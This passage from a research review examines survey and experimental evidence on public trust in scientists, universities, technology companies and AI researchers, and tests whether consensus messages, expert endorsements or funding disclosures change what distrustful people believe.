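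Little's reply defends Coppock's account of how people reason, but it leaves the speaker an important role in getting people to hear the evidence. Suppose a message would move distrustful people by five percentage points if they read it, but only one in ten will read anything from a health agency, so the average effect is half a point. If a pastor can get half of them to read the same message, the effect rises to 2.5 points, even if nobody finds it more convincing because it came from him. He would not need to judge the science or vouch for the agency, as he would if people relied on his word.

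## How far the public trusts scientists, universities and technology companies

A pastor who passes on a health agency's message adds little if most of his congregation already trusts the agency. The value of a go-between therefore depends on how many people distrust the original speaker, and on who they are. In 2026 surveys, 77% of US adults were confident in scientists, 38% in higher education and 20% in large technology companies. These figures exaggerate the gap between scientists and universities, because the pollsters asked different questions and counted the answers differently.

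The 77% comes from a Pew Research Center survey reported in *Americans' confidence in scientists* (Kikuchi, 2026). Pew asked how much confidence people had in scientists to act in the public's best interests, and 28% said "a great deal" and 49% "a fair amount". The other two figures come from Gallup (2026), which phoned 1,001 adults in June, read them a list of institutions and asked how much confidence they had in each: a great deal, quite a lot, some or very little. Gallup counts only the first two answers as confidence. Another 37% had "some" confidence in higher education and 38% had "some" in technology companies. Including those answers raises the figures to 75% and 58%, which puts universities close to scientists.

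### Scientists in general

Americans' confidence in scientists fell from 87% in April 2020 to 73% in 2023 and has since recovered slightly. Nearly all of the lasting decline was among Republicans. Pearson (2026), in *The surprising truth about trust in science*, reports that their confidence dropped from 85% in 2020 to 65% in 2025, while Democrats' went from 91% to 90%. The political scientist James Druckman told her that part of the divide arose because people changed parties. Religious people, who have long trusted science less on average, moved towards the Republicans, and university graduates moved towards the Democrats. Such moves can lower a party's average without anyone losing trust, but they better explain a gap that opened over two decades than a 20-point drop in five years.

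Trends that start in 2020 also make the decline look larger than it was, because trust rose early in the pandemic. Gallup's figure for confidence in the medical system was 36% in 2019, 51% in 2020 and 28% in 2026. It fell 23 points from 2020 but only eight from 2019.

Trust in science followed the same rise and fall worldwide. The Wellcome Global Monitor surveyed more than 140,000 people in 140 countries in 2025. In the 108 countries that also took part in 2018 and 2020, people with at least some trust in science made up 77% of the public in 2018, 80% in 2020 and 72% in 2025, according to CIDRAP's *Trust in science ‘under pressure,’ global survey finds*. The share with little or no trust was 13% in both earlier surveys and 19% in 2025.

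Gavi's *Trust in science falls fastest among those left behind* reports that 39% of people who were living comfortably trusted science "a lot", compared with 20% of those who were struggling. Evelyn Gitau of the Science for Africa Foundation attributes low trust to people's experiences rather than ignorance. In Kenya, people who wanted a COVID-19 vaccine faced online registration and short supplies, and she thinks many concluded that science was not meant for them. Her explanation is plausible but doesn't fit all the answers, since 81% of people in the survey said that scientific work benefits people like them. The survey can show where trust is low, but Michael of Wellcome acknowledges that it can't explain why.

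The United States is an exception to the global decline in some respects. Salisbury, in *Around the World, Trust in Science Is Falling*, notes that 52% of Americans trust science "a lot", twice the worldwide share. Yet in Pew's survey only 28% had a great deal of confidence in scientists to act in the public's best interests. The two surveys differ in other ways too, but the gap is probably partly because Wellcome, the source of the first figure, asked about science and Pew asked about scientists' intentions. People who trust science may still doubt whose interests scientists serve.

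In a 2022–23 survey of 68 countries by Cologna and colleagues, trust in scientists averaged 3.62 on a scale from 1 to 5, and no country had low trust on average. According to the University of Bath's *New global research reveals strong public trust in science*, 78% of people considered scientists qualified, but only 57% considered them honest and 56% thought they were concerned about people's well-being.

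The two global surveys differ on sub-Saharan Africa. Wellcome found some of the lowest trust in the world there, but Cologna and colleagues found relatively high trust in Nigeria and Kenya. Cologna's team surveyed people online in nearly every country, and used only English or French in several African ones, so their sample probably included too many educated people. Wellcome's results for the region are likely to be more accurate.

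The link between politics and trust in scientists also varies by country. Pearson reports that people on the right trusted scientists less in Canada, Brazil, Italy and the United Kingdom. In other countries, such as Indonesia and Malaysia, people on the left trusted them less or politics made no difference. Cultural cognition could explain both patterns if politicians have linked scepticism with the right in some countries and the left in others. Niels Mede, who co-led the 68-country survey, suggests roughly this.

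By these figures, the public has not turned against scientists. Seyd argues that if there is a problem, it is that scientific messages have limited influence. David Bersoff of the Edelman Trust Institute, which runs its own international surveys, similarly told Pearson that scientists are still trusted but "outgunned" by people who communicate more effectively.

### How much the employer matters

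Public trust varies widely between kinds of scientist, which questions about scientists in general don't show. In May 2026, YouGov surveyed 4,262 British adults for King's College London and the charity Sense about Science. *Trust in scientists* (Duffy, Cohen and Morini, 2026) reports that 63% had high trust in scientists in general, meaning a score of at least seven out of ten. The share was 54% for climate scientists, 42% for scientists in government and 34% for scientists in private companies (Research Agenda, *Data*, 2026).

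A second British survey, Public Attitudes to Science 2025, found much higher trust. Ipsos' *Views on scientists and researchers* reports that 87% of people trusted scientists who worked for universities, 84% trusted those at charities, 77% those at environmental groups and 60% those at pharmaceutical companies. The table compares the two groups of scientists that appear in both surveys.

| | King's survey, 2026 | Public Attitudes to Science, 2025 |
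|---|---|---|
| What people judged | Their overall trust in the scientists | Their trust in the scientists to follow the rules of their profession |
| Answers counted | 7 or more out of 10 | "A great deal" or "a fair amount" |
| Scientists in government | 42% | 69% |
| Scientists in private companies | 34% | 48% |

The two surveys measured trust in company scientists differently, so the 14-point gap between them doesn't establish that trust fell by that much in a year. Someone who would give these scientists six out of ten in one survey might say they trust them "a fair amount" in the other, and so count as trusting in only one. The surveys also asked about different things. The furniture restorer may be sure that the chemist follows every regulation in her laboratory and still suspect her of recommending whatever her employer sells.

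Both surveys found less trust in scientists in private companies than in those in government, so this ranking is more reliable than the percentages. Changes within one survey are also informative when the question stays the same. Ipsos found that between 2019 and 2025, the share of Britons who trusted government scientists to follow the rules fell from 76% to 69%, and the share who trusted scientists in private companies to do so fell from 57% to 48%. Answers about other employers were broadly stable, so Britons have become more suspicious of some employers but not of scientists as a profession.

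People mainly suspect scientists of withholding results. In the King's survey, 46% agreed that scientists "won't publish results that their funders don't like", and only 16% disagreed. Only 28% agreed that scientists ignore evidence that contradicts their work. Ipsos found that 24% thought scientists adjusted their findings to get the answers they wanted, down from 36% in 2011.

### "On the side of people like them"

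Duffy and colleagues conclude that trust depends less on whether people see scientists as experts than on whether they feel scientists are "on the side of people like them". Times Higher Education's *Reform UK voters feel scientists are not ‘on their side’* (2026) reports that 71% of Green supporters thought scientists were on their side, compared with 60% of Labour supporters, 50% of Conservatives and 32% of supporters of Reform UK, a right-wing populist party. The gap was wider for climate scientists, with 84% of Green supporters and 19% of Reform supporters having high trust in them.

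This supports Kahan's view that people ask whose side an expert is on, but it doesn't show that expertise is unimportant. If nearly everyone agrees that scientists know their subject, perceived expertise can't explain much of why some people trust scientists and others don't, even if everyone would stop trusting a scientist who turned out to be incompetent. When Ipsos asked which traits mattered most in a scientist, 41% put competence in their top three, compared with 55% for ethical behaviour and 36% for honesty. Feeling that scientists are on your side is also so close to trusting them that a strong link between the two is not very surprising, and a single survey can't show which comes first.

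Only 5% of Britons surveyed rated their trust in scientists at three out of ten or lower. That is roughly 210 people, so findings about them are approximate. In this group, 40% agreed that scientists "care more about social and political causes than about scientific progress", compared with one in ten people with high trust. About a third wanted the government to spend less on science, compared with 2% of people with high trust.

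The King's survey also asked people what would make them more trusting. The most popular answers were scientists correcting misinformation (45%), explaining how their work improves ordinary people's lives (44%) and explaining uncertainties (31%). Only 8% said that nothing would make them more trusting. More in Common's *Institutional trust Science* reports instead that transparency and accessible findings would do the most to build trust. People are not always good at predicting what would change their minds, and whether correcting misinformation appeals to them probably depends on whether they already agree with scientists about what is false.

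### American universities and technology companies

Gallup's figures for universities and technology companies are directly comparable because the same interviewers asked the same question about both. The table shows the share of people with a great deal or quite a lot of confidence in each, and the share with very little or none.

| | Universities: confident | Universities: little or none | Technology companies: confident | Technology companies: little or none |
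|---|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 38% | 25% | 20% | 41% |
| Republicans | 23% | 35% | 29% | 24% |
| Independents | 39% | 27% | 19% | 44% |
| Democrats | 50% | 12% | 13% | 53% |
| Aged 18–34 | 39% | 19% | 16% | 57% |
| Aged 55 and over | 37% | 26% | 23% | 29% |

Confidence in universities was 57% when Gallup first asked in 2015. It fell to 36% by 2023, recovered to 42% in 2025 and then slipped to 38%. The long decline was steepest among Republicans, but Gallup's *Confidence in U.S. Higher Education Slips Back Slightly* attributes the latest drop mainly to Democrats, whose confidence fell from 61% to 50% in a year.

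Much of this discontent is about cost and job preparation rather than the honesty of professors. When Gallup asked people who lacked confidence in higher education for their reasons, 31% mentioned political agendas on campus, 30% the cost and 25% the failure to prepare students for work. Someone who objects to the price of tuition may still trust a university's toxicologists. Of these complaints, only the one about politics gives people an obvious reason to discount what an academic says about a chemical or a vaccine.

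Confidence in technology companies has declined more steadily, from 32% in 2020, when Gallup first asked about them, to 20% in 2026. Gallup's *Confidence in U.S. Institutions Remains Near All-Time Low* reports that the share of Americans with little or no confidence in them jumped from 32% to 41% in the latest year, and that no other institution on the list had a similar increase.

Other countries show a similar but milder pattern. GlobeScan's *Trust in Crisis* (2026) finds that people in its international surveys still rate science and academia above business and government, though trust in all of them is falling. Jones's *Trust in tech companies dropped globally* (2026) reports that trust in technology companies fell three points in Edelman's latest survey, though it rose in a few countries, including China.

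### Doctors and the health system

People often trust someone they deal with in person more than the institution behind them, as the Cumbrian farmers trusted local officials but not the ministry. The share of Americans who are confident in "the medical system", 28%, may therefore be a poor guide to how many would listen to their own doctor. When asked about the system, people may think of insurers, bills and drug companies. They are much more positive about doctors, who were the most trusted of twelve professions in a 32-country Ipsos survey from 2024 that Pearson cites, followed by scientists.

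For its *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026), Morning Consult asked Americans which organizations they trusted to use AI responsibly. The share who trusted healthcare providers and hospitals was one percentage point smaller than the share who did not. For the federal government, the gap was 28 points. The federal government is much more than its health agencies, and using AI responsibly is different from giving sound medical advice. The survey is therefore only indirect evidence that Americans would accept medical advice more readily from a family doctor than from a health agency.

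### AI researchers

Some of the people who warn about AI work at universities and others at the companies that build it, so distrust of either could affect them. AI scientists also have a reputation of their own. Dror Walter and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center asked a national sample of Americans to rate scientists in general, climate scientists and AI scientists on credibility, prudence, lack of bias, willingness to correct mistakes, and benefit to society. The center's *AI Perceived More Negatively than Climate Science or Science in General* summarizes the results, which appeared in *PNAS Nexus* in June 2025. People rated AI scientists below both other groups, mainly because they thought AI science was causing unintended consequences. Ratings did not improve significantly between 2024 and 2025, even as more people came across AI in daily life,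 so unfamiliarity probably doesn't fully explain the lower ratings.

People who consider AI scientists imprudent may still think they understand their subject and report their views honestly. They have good reason to doubt scientists who promise that a product is safe, but less reason to doubt scientists who warn that it may do unforeseen harm, because they already suspect such harm. The low ratings for prudence may therefore weaken reassurances more than warnings, although the survey did not test how people respond to either.

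Walter and colleagues also found that opinions of AI scientists were less politically divided than opinions of climate scientists or of scientists in general. Walter added that AI had not become a partisan issue "at least not yet", but more recent polling suggests that this may be changing. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a March poll of 1,397 adults, 49% of Democrats were very concerned about AI, compared with 28% of Republicans. Most people in both parties were at least somewhat concerned, however, and people can worry about AI without distrusting the scientists who work on it.

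The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for tighter control of advanced AI, commissioned a survey of 2,000 American adults in autumn 2025 on whom they trusted for guidance on AI safety. According to the pollster Bryson Gillette's report, *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), AI researchers at universities were among the most trusted, along with international bodies, researchers at non-profits and independent technology journalists. One person in five trusted nobody, an answer more common among people who had never used AI (35%), conservatives (29%) and people in rural areas (29%).

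Americans who were very concerned about AI's long-term effects were also more likely to trust nobody on the subject, and 30% of them did. Those who knew least about what AI can already do were unusual in trusting company executives and engineers as much as university researchers.

The sponsor has an interest in these results, and the survey gave people descriptions of advanced AI that mentioned critics' warnings of "extreme risks". If the trust question came after these descriptions, as the order of the results suggests, they may have lowered trust in the companies. The preference for academics is still believable, because Morning Consult found a similar ranking with a different question. In Morning Consult's survey, net trust (trust minus distrust) was −3 points for schools and universities, −14 for AI companies and −18 for large technology companies.

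### Whether distrust of academia and of big tech is one attitude

Distrust of universities and distrust of technology companies seem to be different attitudes, because many people hold only one of them. Gallup's published results do not show how each person answered the two questions, but the totals rule out a complete overlap. Among Democrats, 53% have little or no confidence in technology companies and 12% have little or none in universities. Even if all the Democrats who distrust universities also distrust technology companies, about 41% of Democrats distrust only the companies. By the same reasoning, at least 11% of Republicans distrust universities but not technology companies, though this figure is less certain because the poll included only a few hundred Republicans.

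In *Technology is not the Solution to the Crisis of Confidence in Higher Education*, Pepinsky (2026) points out that Americans have lost confidence in both universities and technology companies, but that they trust technology companies less and the gap seems to be growing. In Gallup's data, the gap was nine points in 2024 and 18 in both 2025 and 2026. Pepinsky concludes that universities will not win back the public by embracing products from companies that people trust even less.

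Some people seem to distrust both academics and companies. Americans' average confidence in the 14 institutions that Gallup asks about every year is 27%, one point above the record low, which must partly reflect general disillusionment. In Britain, half of Reform UK's supporters told researchers at King's that scientists were "in cahoots" with politicians and business, as did 27% of the public. People who believe this see academics and companies as partners, so their complaints about one also apply to the other.

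For most Americans, distrust of universities and distrust of technology companies are separate attitudes, held by different people. If a professor and a company engineer make the same claim about AI, Republicans are more likely to discount the professor because of the university, while Democrats and young adults are more likely to discount the engineer because of the company. Switching from one speaker to the other could help with either audience, but it would do little for people who distrust both. They would need to hear the claim from someone outside universities and technology companies.

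## Whether distrustful people discount what experts say

Surveys show who distrusts experts, but not how those people respond to what an expert tells them. Someone with very little confidence in universities might still stop using a solvent after hearing a toxicologist on the news. To measure this effect, researchers have to give the same message to people with high and low trust, and compare each group with similar people who did not get it. Distrustful people discount experts if the message changes their views or behavior less than it changes those of trusting people. If the message backfires, it has a worse effect than no message at all.

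### A backfire among American free-market supporters

The best-known evidence of a backfire comes from John Cook and Stephan Lewandowsky, who otherwise favour consensus messages. Their 2016 experiment is a chapter of Cook's doctoral thesis from the same year, *Closing the “consensus gap” by communicating the scientific consensus on climate change*. They surveyed 325 Americans and 400 Australians online and showed some of them the 97% message as a short text and graphic. They measured political outlook by asking everyone how strongly they supported unregulated free markets.

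People who saw the message estimated agreement among scientists at 91% on average, compared with 57% for those who did not. In the United States, the increase was about the same whatever people thought of free markets. In Australia, the message increased acceptance of human-caused warming more among free-market supporters than among other people. But among the strongest free-market supporters in the United States, those who saw the message accepted human-caused warming less, and trusted climate scientists less, than those who did not.

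Cook and Lewandowsky explained the backfire with a Bayesian network, a set of linked probabilities that Bayes' theorem updates together. In their network, support for free markets affects both a person's trust in climate scientists and their belief in human-caused warming. Trust and belief then determine how likely the person thinks it is that scientists will agree. When the person learns that scientists do agree, the network uses that information to update both trust and belief. They fitted the network's probabilities to the answers from each country. The table shows the fitted probability that a person would expect a consensus on human-caused warming for each combination of trust and belief.

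| What the person assumes | United States | Australia |
|---|---|---|
| Scientists untrustworthy, humans not causing warming | 0.84 | 0.48 |
| Scientists untrustworthy, humans causing warming | 0.04 | 0.94 |
| Scientists trustworthy, humans not causing warming | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Scientists trustworthy, humans causing warming | 0.77 | 0.98 |

Cook and Lewandowsky emphasize the 0.84, which they take to mean that distrustful Americans expect scientists to manufacture a consensus, through collusion or groupthink, even if humans are not causing warming. But as in the simpler model of a distrustful listener, this expectation can only weaken the effect of what experts say, not reverse it.

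The backfire also depends on the 0.04, which implies that untrustworthy scientists would almost never agree on human-caused warming if it were real. An American at the top of the free-market scale starts out 18% confident that humans are causing warming. By the fitted numbers, this person thinks a consensus is about two and a half times as likely if humans are not causing warming as if they are, so hearing of one lowers their confidence to 8%. With 0.84 in place of 0.04, the same message raises their confidence to 22%.

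It is hard to see why anyone would believe that scientists agree only on falsehoods. Few people distrust climate scientists and also accept human-caused warming, so the data probably provide little information about that number. The model shows that people could follow Bayes' theorem and still shift their beliefs away from the consensus, but it doesn't show that these Americans reasoned this way, and nobody asked them whether they thought the consensus was fabricated.

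The evidence for the backfire itself is also weak. The difference between the two countries in the message's effect on belief in warming fell just short of statistical significance, and strong free-market supporters were only a fraction of 325 people. Cook and Lewandowsky also measured trust after the message, so some of the distrust they found may have been a reaction to it.

Van der Linden, Leiserowitz and Maibach's replication with 6,301 Americans did not reproduce the backfire. Conservatives were more likely than others to move towards the consensus. The replication used a briefer message and sorted people by ideology rather than by their views on markets, so it could have missed a backfire in a small group of free-market enthusiasts. But a backfire among conservatives in general should have shown up in a sample nearly twenty times as large as the original's. A 2023 meta-analysis by Rode,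 Dent and Ditto, cited by Czarnek and Kossowska (2024) in *Strong correlational but no causal evidence*, concluded that consensus messages may irritate conservatives but found no evidence that they backfire.

People can even become more suspicious of scientists while moving towards their view. Orchinik and colleagues found this in *Learning About Scientists from Climate Consensus Messaging* (2023), which had the same design as their 2024 experiment and asked participants to imagine different levels of scientific agreement. As agreement rose, Republicans and independents saw the scientists who accepted human-caused warming as more biased, while Democrats saw them as less biased, but average belief in human-caused warming rose in all three groups. The participants considered five levels of agreement in turn, which may have encouraged steadily rising answers.

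### Consensus messages in 27 countries

For *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (2024), Većkalov, Geiger and colleagues recruited 10,527 people, largely through social media. A third were told that 97% of climate scientists agree that human-caused climate change is happening. Another third were also told that 88% of climate scientists consider climate change a crisis, and the rest saw neither statement. The longer message worked no better than the short one.

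The 97% message raised estimates of scientific agreement by 0.47 standard deviations, so the average person who saw it gave a higher estimate than about 68% of the people who did not (50% would mean no effect). People's own beliefs changed much less. Belief that climate change is real rose by 0.06 standard deviations and belief that humans are causing it rose by 0.10, or about 52% and 54% on the same scale. Worry rose by about 0.05. The researchers found no direct effect on support for public action, with an estimate of 0.02 and data that slightly favoured no effect.

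The message raised estimates of agreement more among people with low trust in climate scientists, and somewhat more among people on the political right. Većkalov and Geiger's team had predicted a larger increase among people who trusted the scientists. The result contradicts the common advice if that advice means that distrustful people ignore what experts tell them.

However, people with low trust also started with lower estimates of expert agreement, so their estimates could rise more even if they gave the message less weight. Suppose a trusting person estimates 90% agreement and a distrustful person estimates 75%, and both are told the figure is 97%. If the trusting person closes four-fifths of the gap, their estimate rises by 5.6 points. If the distrustful person closes only half of the gap, their estimate rises by 11 points.

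The researchers looked for this pattern and found signs of it. They concluded that a left-leaning person who starts with an estimate of 75% will probably move further than a right-leaning person who starts at the same point. Right-leaning people moved more overall because more of them started low. The researchers explain the result for trust in the same way, by distrustful people's lower starting estimates. So distrustful people may well discount the message somewhat and still learn more from it than anyone else.

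The finding about trust applies only to what people thought scientists believed. The researchers did not test whether distrustful people changed their own beliefs as much as trusting people did. They did find that belief that climate change is real rose more among people who began with low estimates of agreement among scientists. This is encouraging, since many distrustful people are in that group, but the researchers did not find the same pattern for belief that humans are causing climate change, worry about it, or support for public action.

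The sample may also have included few people who strongly distrust scientists. About 68% of participants had university degrees, and before they saw any message, their average estimate of agreement among climate scientists was about 85%. People who think climate science is a fraud are probably less likely to volunteer for a study of it.

### Polish adults and the COVID-19 vaccines

Gabriela Czarnek and Małgorzata Kossowska ran two experiments in Poland, where nearly half the population was unvaccinated although vaccines were free and easy to get. They measured people's trust before showing them a consensus message, then measured their attitudes and how much they thought medical scientists agreed. In December 2021, they told some participants that 97% of medical scientists considered the COVID-19 vaccines safe. In June 2022, they told others that 97% agreed the vaccines were safe and effective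 against severe illness. The comparison groups read that 97% of medical scientists consider oral hygiene essential for healthy teeth and gums.

The vaccine messages raised estimates of agreement by 9 or 10 percentage points, and in the first experiment most of the increase remained a week later. The effect was largest among distrustful people. In the second experiment, among people who answered the questions only after the message, it raised estimates by about 16 points for those with low trust in scientists and 7 points for those with high trust. Czarnek and Kossowska attribute such differences to distrustful people's lower starting estimates, as does the 27-country study.

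The messages did not reliably change people's attitudes toward the vaccines, their support for measures such as vaccination certificates, or their intention to get a first dose or a booster. In the second experiment, the results for people who answered the questions both before and after the message rule out average gains of more than about a tenth of a point on the five-point scales for attitudes and policy support.

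Distrust can't explain this result on its own, because the message also failed with people who trusted scientists. Czarnek and Kossowska had expected distrustful people to learn what experts think and disregard it, and trusting people to change their attitudes, but they found no consistent evidence that the effect depended on trust. They suggest that the message came too late. They point to a study from July 2021 that included a Polish sample and found a small positive effect among people who did not already think that nearly all experts agreed.

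The second experiment also measured reactance, the resentment people feel when they think someone is pressuring them. Participants who saw the vaccine message felt more resentment than those who read about oral hygiene, especially if they distrusted scientists. But people who felt more resentment did not respond to the message any differently, and no group became less favorable toward the vaccines.

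In the first experiment, the researchers excluded 134 people who found the information they were shown hard to believe, so distrustful people were probably underrepresented in its results. The second experiment had no such exclusion and produced the same results.

### Medical endorsements in Italy and Britain

Two trials in spring 2021 tested whether an endorsement from medical experts could persuade people to get vaccinated. The same team ran both, using seven surveys ten days apart. The messages answered concerns that participants had raised earlier, such as how quickly companies had developed the vaccines. Each survey asked about vaccination before showing the next message, so the answers reflected messages from at least several days earlier.

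*Countering vaccine hesitancy through medical expert endorsement* (Ronzani, Panizza and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment with 2,277 people in Italy. Everyone received the same messages. Half the participants read that most of the doctors and researchers in a survey agreed with each message, and the other half read only that most "respondents" did. *Medical Expert Endorsement Fails to Reduce Vaccine Hesitancy in U.K. Residents* (Panizza, Ronzani and colleagues, 2023) reports the British trial, which had 2,247 participants and a comparison group that received no messages.

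| | Italy | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison group | Same messages, endorsed by "respondents" | No messages |
| Vaccinated, expert group (of those offered a dose) | 63.4% | 61.7% |
| Vaccinated, comparison group (of those offered a dose) | 62.6% | 59.6% |
| Effect on intention to vaccinate | +1.6 percentage points | None detected |
| Effect on belief that vaccines protect people | Small increase | None detected |

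The Italian gains are weaker evidence than they appear. The group that received expert endorsements happened to start out less convinced that vaccines protect people. Chance differences like this tend to shrink over time, so some of the gain in belief could have occurred without any endorsement. In the British trial, the comparison group saw neither the arguments nor the endorsement, so the trial measured the combined effect of both, and it found none.

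Neither trial rules out a useful effect on vaccination. Only 578 Italians and 812 Britons in the analyses had been offered a dose, so the margin of error on the difference between groups was about 8 percentage points in Italy and 7 in Britain. The Czech charts' effect of 4 points is smaller than either margin. Italians in the expert group were more likely to have booked or tried to book an appointment (60.1% versus 55.3%), but this difference could easily be due to chance.

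The trials provide even less evidence about distrustful people. Ronzani and colleagues write that the effects held regardless of participants' trust in science, but they only adjusted their estimate for differences in trust, which they measured at the end. They did not compare the endorsement's effect on people with high and low trust. Panizza and colleagues state in their title that expert endorsement failed to reduce hesitancy. But in Britain, where the vaccination campaign was further ahead, only 32 of the people who completed every survey had been unwilling to get vaccinated at the start. The researchers acknowledge that having so few reluctant participants left little room for intentions to improve.

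A sceptic who asked about the endorsement might also have found it unconvincing. The "majority of experts" in the British trial was a majority of ten researchers whom the team had contacted by word of mouth. The messages did not name the researchers or say how many there were, so a suspicious reader could not check who they were.

### Changing trust itself

Many surveys during the pandemic found that people who trusted scientists were more willing to keep their distance, wear masks and get vaccinated. Officials often concluded that raising trust would improve compliance. *No evidence for causal effects of trust in science on intentions* (Wingen, Posten and Dohle, 2025) reports the same link in Germany, where trust in scientists correlated at 0.58 with the intention to get vaccinated. It then reports three experiments that tested whether changing trust would change intentions.

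Participants read ten real statements that well-known scientists had made about COVID-19, and learned after each one whether it had proved correct. Eight of the ten were correct in the high-trust version and two in the low-trust version. Both versions quoted the same scientists on topics such as symptoms and the timing of waves, but not on whether masks or vaccines work. Trust differed between the versions by 0.7 to 0.9 points on a seven-point scale. In a pilot test, the statements affected how people rated scientists' integrity and benevolence as well as their expertise.

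Across 3,761 people, those who read the high-trust version and those who read the low-trust version had almost the same intentions to keep a distance, wash their hands, wear a mask or get vaccinated. In the first experiment, the high-trust group was slightly less willing to get vaccinated. The researchers wondered whether the scientists' mistakes had frightened the low-trust group into taking more care, so they measured fear in the next experiment. They found no difference in fear, and the unexpected effect on vaccination did not recur.

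The statements in the experiments changed trust by about 0.6 standard deviations. If the surveys' correlation between trust and vaccination intentions were entirely causal, intentions should have risen by more than a third of a standard deviation. The estimated effect was slightly below zero, and even the top of its margin of error was only 0.07 standard deviations. By this rough calculation, the kind of trust that the experiments changed could account for at most about a fifth of the correlation.

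Wingen and colleagues accept that trust built over years could still matter. Someone who has relied on doctors since childhood may have formed habits that ten statements cannot undo in a few minutes. The experiments also took place in one country, with people who had already heard a lot of advice about masks and vaccines. Participants received no new advice after their trust had changed, so the results do not show how distrust affects someone's response to a new claim.

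The study does cast doubt on a common use of surveys. If a survey shows that people who distrust scientists are less likely to get vaccinated, a health agency can use that to find them, but it can't conclude that raising their trust would change their minds. Political outlook or past experience with doctors might affect both trust and vaccination. Some people may also decide against a vaccine first and then come to distrust the scientists who recommend it.

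### Where the common advice holds

Expert authority does influence distrustful people's estimates of how many scientists agree. When researchers told people the level of agreement, distrustful people corrected their estimates by more points than trusting people did, in 27 countries and in both Polish experiments. They may still have given the message less weight than trusting people who started from the same estimate.

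There is good evidence that expert messages don't backfire on distrustful people's beliefs, but only weak evidence on whether those people discount the messages. The 27-country experiment found such small average effects on belief that a difference between trusting and distrustful people would be very hard to detect. If a message strengthened the beliefs of trusting people by 0.10 standard deviations and those of distrustful people by half as much, a study would need about 50,000 participants, split evenly by trust, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. None of these experiments came close to that size, so their failure to find a smaller change among distrustful people is not evidence that both groups changed equally.

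A single statement of expert agreement usually does little to change anyone's support for a policy. If an agency's message doesn't change distrustful people's views on a policy, the agency should check whether it changed trusting people's views before blaming distrust.

Evidence on whether people act on expert messages matters most but is the least complete. The Czech charts increased vaccination in a population with ordinary trust in doctors, while the Italian and British trials were too small to confirm or rule out a similar gain. None of the three established whether distrustful people are less likely than trusting people to act on an expert message. The common advice could still be right about vaccination itself, but surveys linking trust with vaccination are not enough to show that it is.

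## What commercial and political ties do to an expert's word

The experiments on consensus messages compared people who already differed in how much they trusted scientists. Other researchers have created doubt by giving everyone the same finding and telling only some people that a company paid for it, or that its publisher supports a presidential candidate. Since those people are chosen at random, differences in politics or past experience can't explain the result.

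### Doctors and drug-company money

Science-Based Medicine's *News flash doctors aren't all compliant pharma drones* describes an experiment that Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues published in 2012 on how doctors react to research funding. The researchers invented three drugs and wrote short summaries of trials that tested them. Each summary described a trial of high, medium or low quality, and either named no funder, named the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), or named a drug company with financial ties to the trial's lead author. Every doctor read three summaries, together covering all three quality levels and all three funding conditions.

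The doctors could tell good trials from bad ones, but they discounted company-funded trials whatever their quality. When a company had paid for the trial, the odds that a doctor had confidence in the results were 29% lower than when the summary named no funder, and the odds of being willing to prescribe the drug were 32% lower. Doctors were about half as willing to prescribe drugs from company-funded trials as drugs from NIH-funded ones. The researchers were concerned that even large, well-designed trials lost credibility, because they thought a trial's methods should matter more than its funder (Petrie-Flom Center, 2012).

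Two later experiments found no such drop in trust. Buffel du Vaure, Boutron and colleagues (2014), in *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts*, gave 354 French family doctors one summary each from a set of 75 real company-funded trials. Some versions disclosed the funding, some also disclosed the authors' financial ties, and the rest disclosed neither. Compared with no disclosure, doctors' confidence on a 0-to-10 scale was 0.2 points higher with the funding disclosed and 0.4 points lower with both disclosed, and neither difference was significant. Tijdink, Smulders and colleagues (2019), in *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes*, asked 395 Dutch psychiatrists to rate a trial of an invented antipsychotic. They rated its credibility 4.6 out of 10 on average with company funding disclosed and 4.8 without.

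The psychiatrists believed that a drug company can influence study results, giving that statement an average of 8.0 out of 10. Yet they did not apply this suspicion to the summary they read. They did find the trial less credible when the new drug did well, perhaps because they knew that journals publish too many successes.

The designs may explain the difference. NEJM's *Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians* (2012) points out that Kesselheim's 269 doctors knew the study was about funding disclosure. They also saw different funders side by side. The French and Dutch doctors read one summary each and did not know what the researchers were comparing. They may also have assumed that a company had paid for any new drug's trial, in which case the disclosure added nothing. Neither later experiment included a publicly funded trial, which is where Kesselheim found the largest gap. The French study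 could have missed a drop of a full point, but the Dutch one makes a drop of more than half a point unlikely. Doctors seem to trust company-funded research less when something draws their attention to the funding, and a line at the foot of a summary often doesn't.

Company-funded research deserves some discount. In *The Conflict-of-Interest Discount in the Marketplace of Ideas*, Barrios, Lancieri and colleagues (2025) combined medical reviews published between 1998 and 2023 and found that company-sponsored studies were 1.4 times as likely as others to report significant results that favoured the sponsor. The gap was very large for observational studies and much smaller for randomized trials. So a doctor who doubts a good randomized trial as much as a weak study, only because of who funded it, is probably too harsh on the trial. David Gorski, a surgeon, objects in Science-Based Medicine that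 selective reporting can distort even the best-designed trial.

### Company partners and safeguards

Members of the public react to a company's involvement more consistently than doctors do. In *Perceived conflict of interest in health science partnerships*, Besley, McCright and colleagues (2017) asked 526 Americans about a planned study of whether small amounts of trans fats in food are harmful. The study's partners were some combination of the food company Kellogg's, Purdue University, the CDC and the Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaigning non-profit. Participants rated on a seven-point scale how fair they expected the research to be, including whether the partners would hide findings they disliked.

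Including Kellogg's in a research partnership lowered expected fairness by 0.92 points in an experiment on trans fats and by 0.73 in one on genetically modified grain. Respectable partners did not make up for this. In the trans fats experiment, Purdue alone scored 5.17, Purdue with Kellogg's 4.23, and all four partners together 4.56. Adding the non-profit raised expected fairness by 0.41 points in the trans fats experiment and 0.27 in the grain experiment, while adding the university or the government agency made no reliable difference. When the researchers asked another group to explain their views, 69% of those whose partnership included Kellogg's called it a problematic partner, and one said it reminded them of the tobacco industry.

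These participants were judging research that nobody had done yet, so the results show what people expect of a partnership, not how much they would believe its findings. They came from an online job site, and the trans fats experiment had only about 35 people for each combination of partners.

A follow-up, *Conflict of Interest Mitigation Procedures May Have Little Influence*, tested three safeguards: a rule keeping the funders at arm's length from the university's researchers, an independent advisory board to oversee the project, and a promise to publish all the data and analyses. The advisory board was the closest any of these experiments came to an outside audit. The second of the follow-up's two experiments, with 1,076 people, compared a university working with Kellogg's to the same university working with the non-profit.

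| Partnership and safeguards | Expected fairness (1–7) |
|---|---|
| University and non-profit, none described | 5.81 |
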